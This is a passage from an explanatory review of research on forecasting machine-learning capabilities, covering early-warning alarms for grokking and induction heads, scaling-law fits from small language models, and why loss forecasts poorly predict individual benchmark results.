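The formula fits the finished runs closely (R² = 0.99), but it is hard to use for predicting when a network will generalise. It puts the signal at about step 2,200 for a network that generalises at step 10,000 and at about step 2,300 for one that generalises at step 20,000. Someone who saw the signal at step 2,250 could hardly tell these cases apart without other information, such as the learning rate. For networks that generalise after about step 39,000, the formula gives a warning time longer than the whole run, which is impossible.

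### Alarms tested on new runs

A fair test of an alarm needs runs that were not used to design it, including some in which the jump never happens. Wang, Ying and Kanamori (2026) ran a small test of this kind in *Distributional Spectral Diagnostics for Localizing Grokking Transitions*. At each step they recorded the probabilities that a transformer gave to the right answers for 100 training sums. They fitted a simple linear rule to how these probabilities changed over a short window of training, and measured the rule's error. The alarm went off when this error stayed above ten times its usual level for two windows in a row.

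They then applied the alarm to 17 runs with new random seeds, five of which grokked.

| Error needed for an alarm | Grokking runs caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 5 times the usual level, in one window | 5 of 5 | 11 of 12 |
| 10 times, in two windows in a row | 4 of 5 | 6 of 12 |
| 20 times, in one window | 2 of 5 | 3 of 12 |

With the chosen rule, only four of the ten alarms were correct. Those four came a median of 1,068 steps before generalisation, but the uncertainty range was 142 to 2,426 steps. On another set of seeds, the same rule gave almost no alarms, and none were correct. Training stopped at 6,000 steps, so some of the runs counted as false alarms might have generalised later.

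Simply guessing the average from earlier runs would have predicted the timing better than the alarm did. In the main set of runs, networks with a weight decay of 1 generalised at step 3,398 on average, with a spread of about 361 steps, so one could have predicted step 3,400 for the next run without looking at any signal. An alarm adds information about timing only if it is more accurate than this kind of guess.

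### A blind forecast of induction heads

Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, set a stricter test and applied it to induction heads, which also form in real language models. Induction heads depend on an earlier head that labels each token with the one before it, and Howe treated the appearance of this earlier head as a sign that the model would soon be able to copy repeated text.

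The main experiment trained 30 two-layer transformers on an artificial language, with identical settings and different random seeds. They learned to copy between steps 5,650 and 7,400. The earlier head appeared a median of 975 steps before copying, and the runs learned to copy in almost the same order as they developed the head (rank correlation 0.977). A threshold in the training loss predicted the order equally well but gave a median warning of only 50 steps, so it mostly detected a jump already under way.

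Howe also trained 15 networks that could not learn to copy, either because their text contained no repetition or because they had only one layer. None of them set off the alarm.

Howe then fixed the rule in advance, predicting that copying would follow 825 to 1,125 steps after the earlier head reached a set strength. In ten new runs with a wider network and less repetition, all ten jumps fell within this range. In ten runs on a different artificial language, nine did. These forecasts were better than guessing from past averages, because their range spanned only 300 steps, while the original runs alone had differed by up to 1,750.

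The rule failed in two other tests. Howe designed a language in which knowing the previous token was useful in itself, so the earlier head formed even in networks that could never learn to copy. The rule gave false alarms for all ten of these networks, but none when it also required a slight improvement in copying. Halving the learning rate or the batch size also made the forecast fail, because the wait more than doubled.

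Across 80 runs, however, the warning came fairly consistently at about 84% of the time to the jump. Howe turned this into a new rule, that the jump comes at between 1.11 and 1.36 times the step of the warning. The rule covered all five runs in a further blind test, but this test was easier to pass because the predicted range was wider. A warning at step 5,000 gives a range from 5,550 to 6,800, four times as wide as the original one.

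In the same work, Howe also tested alarms meant to predict grokking, with discouraging results. On small arithmetic tasks, none of the alarms Howe tried could keep the false-alarm rate to 5%, because networks that could not generalise often showed more apparent progress than those about to do so. On handwritten digits, an alarm gave early warnings in new runs, but thresholds fitted on digits failed on arithmetic and vice versa. Alarms that relied on the weight norm failed when Howe changed training so that the norm no longer tracked generalisation.

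Public language models give some evidence that timing can carry over between sizes. Howe examined checkpoints (copies saved during training) of Pythia models with 70, 160 and 410 million parameters, which shared the same batch size and context length. In all three, copying appeared between the checkpoints at about 1.1 and 2.1 billion tokens. A developer who had trained only the smallest model could have forecast the timing in the largest to within that interval. In OLMo-2, a newer public family, the earlier head was present at 1 billion tokens and copying was still absent. The next checkpoint Howe reports is at 21 billion tokens, so the warning gives little information about exactly when copying appeared.

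Howe's method depends on knowing which circuit comes first. Researchers know this for induction heads, but for few of the abilities that worry them. The forecasts also cover only one ability in two-layer networks, and Howe registered the predictions in his own public repository instead of with a third party. A laboratory that trains one very large model can't repeat the run 30 times to calibrate an alarm, but it could calibrate one on smaller models and check whether the 84% fraction stays the same as model size increases.

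### What loss a larger model will reach

Researchers who forecast loss usually train small language models on ordinary text, fit a scaling law and extend the curve. Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer (2025), in *(Mis)Fitting*, surveyed more than 50 scaling papers and found that 45 described the trend with a power law, but most left out details needed to reproduce it. According to Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, the survey also found that scaling laws fitted to models of 100 million parameters or fewer are unreliable.

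Lourie and colleagues tested whether such small models are the problem. They trained language models on educational web pages and fitted a formula of the same form as Chinchilla's to the models with 4, 8, 17 and 34 million parameters. They checked their choices on models with 67 and 134 million parameters and kept models with 268 million for the final test.

At each model size, the researchers tried many random combinations of seven training settings (hyperparameters), including the learning rate, batch size and weight decay. The formula describes the best loss a model of a given size can reach, so fitting it requires finding settings close to the best. No scaling law was visible with only four combinations per size, but 256 gave an accurate one.

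Small models need so many attempts because few combinations of settings work well for them. At 4 million parameters, 7.9% of random combinations came within 0.1 bits per character of the best loss, compared with 28.1% at 134 million.

| Combinations tried | Chance of a near-best one at 4 million parameters | Chance at 134 million | Scaling law fitted to the small models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 28% | 73% | Not visible |
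| 16 | 73% | 99.5% | Too noisy to estimate |
| 64 | 99.5% | Almost certain | Clear but imprecise |
| 256 | Almost certain | Almost certain | Accurate |

A margin of 0.1 bits is still loose, which is why 64 combinations were not enough. In the best version of the experiment, the formula's typical error at 268 million parameters was only about 0.004 bits per character.

Poor tuning can also bias the forecast. If small models fall further short of their best loss than larger ones do, the fitted curve will be too steep and will overestimate the improvement from making models even larger.

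Lourie and colleagues also estimated how many independent directions in the space of settings affect the loss near its best value. This number, γ, fell towards one as models grew. If random noise is ignored, the typical shortfall after M random attempts shrinks as

M^(−2/γ)

Making ten times as many attempts cuts the shortfall by a factor of 100 when γ is 1, but by a factor of only about 4.6 when γ is 3. Researchers need the most attempts with small models, which also take the least compute to train. If the amount of training text grows in proportion to the model, one run at a billion parameters takes as much compute as 1,024 runs at 34 million or 65,536 at 4 million.

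Other choices mattered less for finding the law but still affected its precision. Gradually lowering the learning rate at the end of training cut the forecast's squared error by 98%. The method of counting parameters, which researchers have often argued about, made little difference.

Differences in tuning therefore explain much of the disagreement between the two findings. Researchers in the surveyed literature commonly try a small grid of settings, and small models tuned this way do give unreliable scaling laws. With much more tuning, the law appears in models as small as 4 million parameters. However, this positive result comes from one collection of text and one family of architectures, and the forecast reached only to eight times the size of the largest model used in the fit.

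### How errors grow with distance

Longer forecasts are much less certain. Lourie and colleagues show why with a simplified case in which researchers already know the part of the loss that no model can remove. The rest then falls on a straight line when both axes are logarithmic. If the models used for the fit have log sizes u₁ to u_K, with mean ū, a small error at size j is multiplied in the forecast at log size u by

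1/K + (u − ū)(u_j − ū) / Σ(u_k − ū)²

When the line is fitted to the four sizes from 4 to 34 million parameters, a measurement that is 1% too high at 34 million makes the forecast about 1.6% too high at 268 million and 4% too high at 70 billion. Errors at the ends of the fitted range affect the forecast most because they tilt the line.

Researchers also have to estimate the part of the loss that can't be removed, and small models' losses are too far above that minimum to show its value. When Lourie and colleagues repeated the fit on independent samples of runs, the curves agreed near the data but implied very different minimums.

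Uncertainty about the floor can reverse a practical conclusion. Lourie and colleagues compared transformers with normalisation layers placed before each block of computation (pre-norm) or after it (post-norm). They fitted curves at 4 and 34 million parameters and checked them at 134 million. Pre-norm did better at the sizes they tested and was easier to tune. The curves predicted that post-norm would eventually win if each design had its own floor, but that pre-norm would stay ahead if they shared one. They chose pre-norm for its measured performance and ease of tuning, not because of the extrapolation. The field had made the same choice after several years of larger experiments.

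### Miniature language models and grokking networks

The success of these forecasts gives little support to forecasts based on grokking experiments. A language model with 4 million parameters learns the same task as a much larger one, from the same kind of text, and the loss measures the same thing for both. Lourie and colleagues used 32 tokens per parameter from a collection of 100 billion tokens, so even their largest models could be trained without repeating text. They could change the model's size and keep almost everything else the same.

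A network that learns modular addition has a different task and different data from a language model, so its loss on held-out sums doesn't belong on the same scaling curve as a language model's loss on web pages. In Ziming Liu's terms, a miniature language model simplifies the network but keeps the complex data, while the usual grokking experiment simplifies both.

The tuning result bears on the argument between Pope and the researchers who see grokking as a model of sudden gains. Many grokking networks have well under a million parameters. If sensitivity to training settings keeps increasing as models shrink below 4 million parameters, a delay that appears only at certain settings could be partly due to the networks' small size. That would support Pope's view of the delay, but Lourie and colleagues studied language models and did not test networks on arithmetic.

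### Which abilities a larger model will have

An accurate forecast of loss still leaves open what the model will be able to do. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined published results on 46 language model tests, including question answering and common-sense reasoning. They checked whether scores on each test followed a simple curve as the loss fell. For a loss L, a typical curve has the form

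score = a × e^(cL) + b

with a, b and c fitted to each test. Only 18 of the 46 tests, or 39%, improved in this predictable way.

Among the other 28, some scores fell as models improved, some rose and then fell, and others were very noisy or had no trend. In one group, scores stayed low and then rose steeply, as in an emergent ability. Sudden jumps are therefore only one of the problems a forecaster faces, and grokking does little to explain scores that get worse with scale.

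The result also depends on how researchers run the experiment. The 2025 study compared ten tests found in two large collections of results, and three of them behaved differently in the two. On a test of common sense, scores rose and fell in one collection but improved smoothly in the other, which differed in details such as the number of answer options. On a reading test, one collection showed no trend because its models covered too narrow a range of losses. The 39% figure therefore describes a particular set of experiments, and better measurement might raise it.

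Even the text used to measure loss can change the conclusion. Researchers had trained some models on a web collection called C4 and others on one called RedPajama. When they compared models at the same loss on a conversational question-answering test, the RedPajama models did better if loss was measured on C4 text, but the C4 models did better if it was measured on computer code.

### Equal loss and equal ability

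When the training text stays the same, loss is a much better guide. *Small-Scale Experiments* describes a 2025 finding by Mayilvahanan and colleagues that models with equal pretraining loss have similar abilities even if they differ in size, architecture or training settings. Du and colleagues found the same for models of three sizes. Lourie and colleagues checked this on their pre-norm and post-norm models, and on several tests the scores of both designs followed the same trend.

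Forecasts of loss from small experiments help researchers choose between two designs. If one design needs less compute to reach every level of loss, it should also need less compute to gain any ability that depends on loss, and researchers don't have to know which abilities those are. The forecasts are much less useful for predicting whether the next model will be able to carry out a particular task, because the trend for that task may bend or jump at a loss that no model has reached yet.

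Zhao and colleagues also found, using exam questions, that individual runs with equal loss can get different results. Lourie and colleagues in one place describe the relationship more cautiously, as a similar spread of abilities at each loss. On that reading, the loss determines only the probability that a given run has an ability.

Researchers who want to forecast an ability from model size therefore have to forecast the loss and then convert it into a score, and errors in the first step can grow in the second. In the earlier example, an ability appears at a loss of 2.2, which a model should reach at about 1.5 billion parameters according to the corrected Chinchilla formula. If the loss forecast is off by 0.05 in either direction, a little over 2%, the ability could appear anywhere from 1 billion to 2.6 billion parameters.

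This calculation also requires knowing the threshold. If every model so far has scored at chance, the scores don't show whether the ability will appear in the next model or only in one a hundred times larger.

Fine-tuning small models may help forecast when larger ones will gain an ability. In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (2024), Snell and colleagues found that fine-tuning on a task can reveal an ability in models too small to show it in ordinary testing. Researchers could fine-tune a series of small models on the task, find the loss at which they begin to succeed, and use it to estimate when a larger model will succeed without fine-tuning. Fine-tuning may work partly by teaching the model the format of the test.

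Tests of a fine-tuned model measure what it can do after extra training. To predict from them what an untuned model can do, researchers need past cases that show how large the gap between tuned and untuned models usually is. That gap could be different for an ability that nobody has seen emerge before.

### A steady index and a sudden pass

Recent models show how a fairly steady average can coexist with a sudden change on one test. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks on a single scale. Epoch AI reported in a September 2026 data insight that the best score had been rising by about 14 points a year since September 2024. In November, it reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 174, up from the previous high of 169, set by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. That was ahead of the earlier trend, but five points is only about four months of progress at 14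 points a year.

The UK AI Security Institute gives a pass-or-fail example in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra Solve Zero Energy* (December 2026). In every completed run, both models passed the institute's hardest test of breaking into a simulated company network. An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had never passed it.

These models may differ in their training data and methods as well as their size, so the change from failure to success isn't evidence of a phase transition. But it shows why a forecast of average progress is of limited use to someone who needs to know when a model will pass a particular test. Extending the index would have correctly predicted that the next model would be better, but not that it would always pass a test the earlier model never passed. To forecast that change, researchers would have needed a graded score that showed how close the earlier model had come to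 passing.
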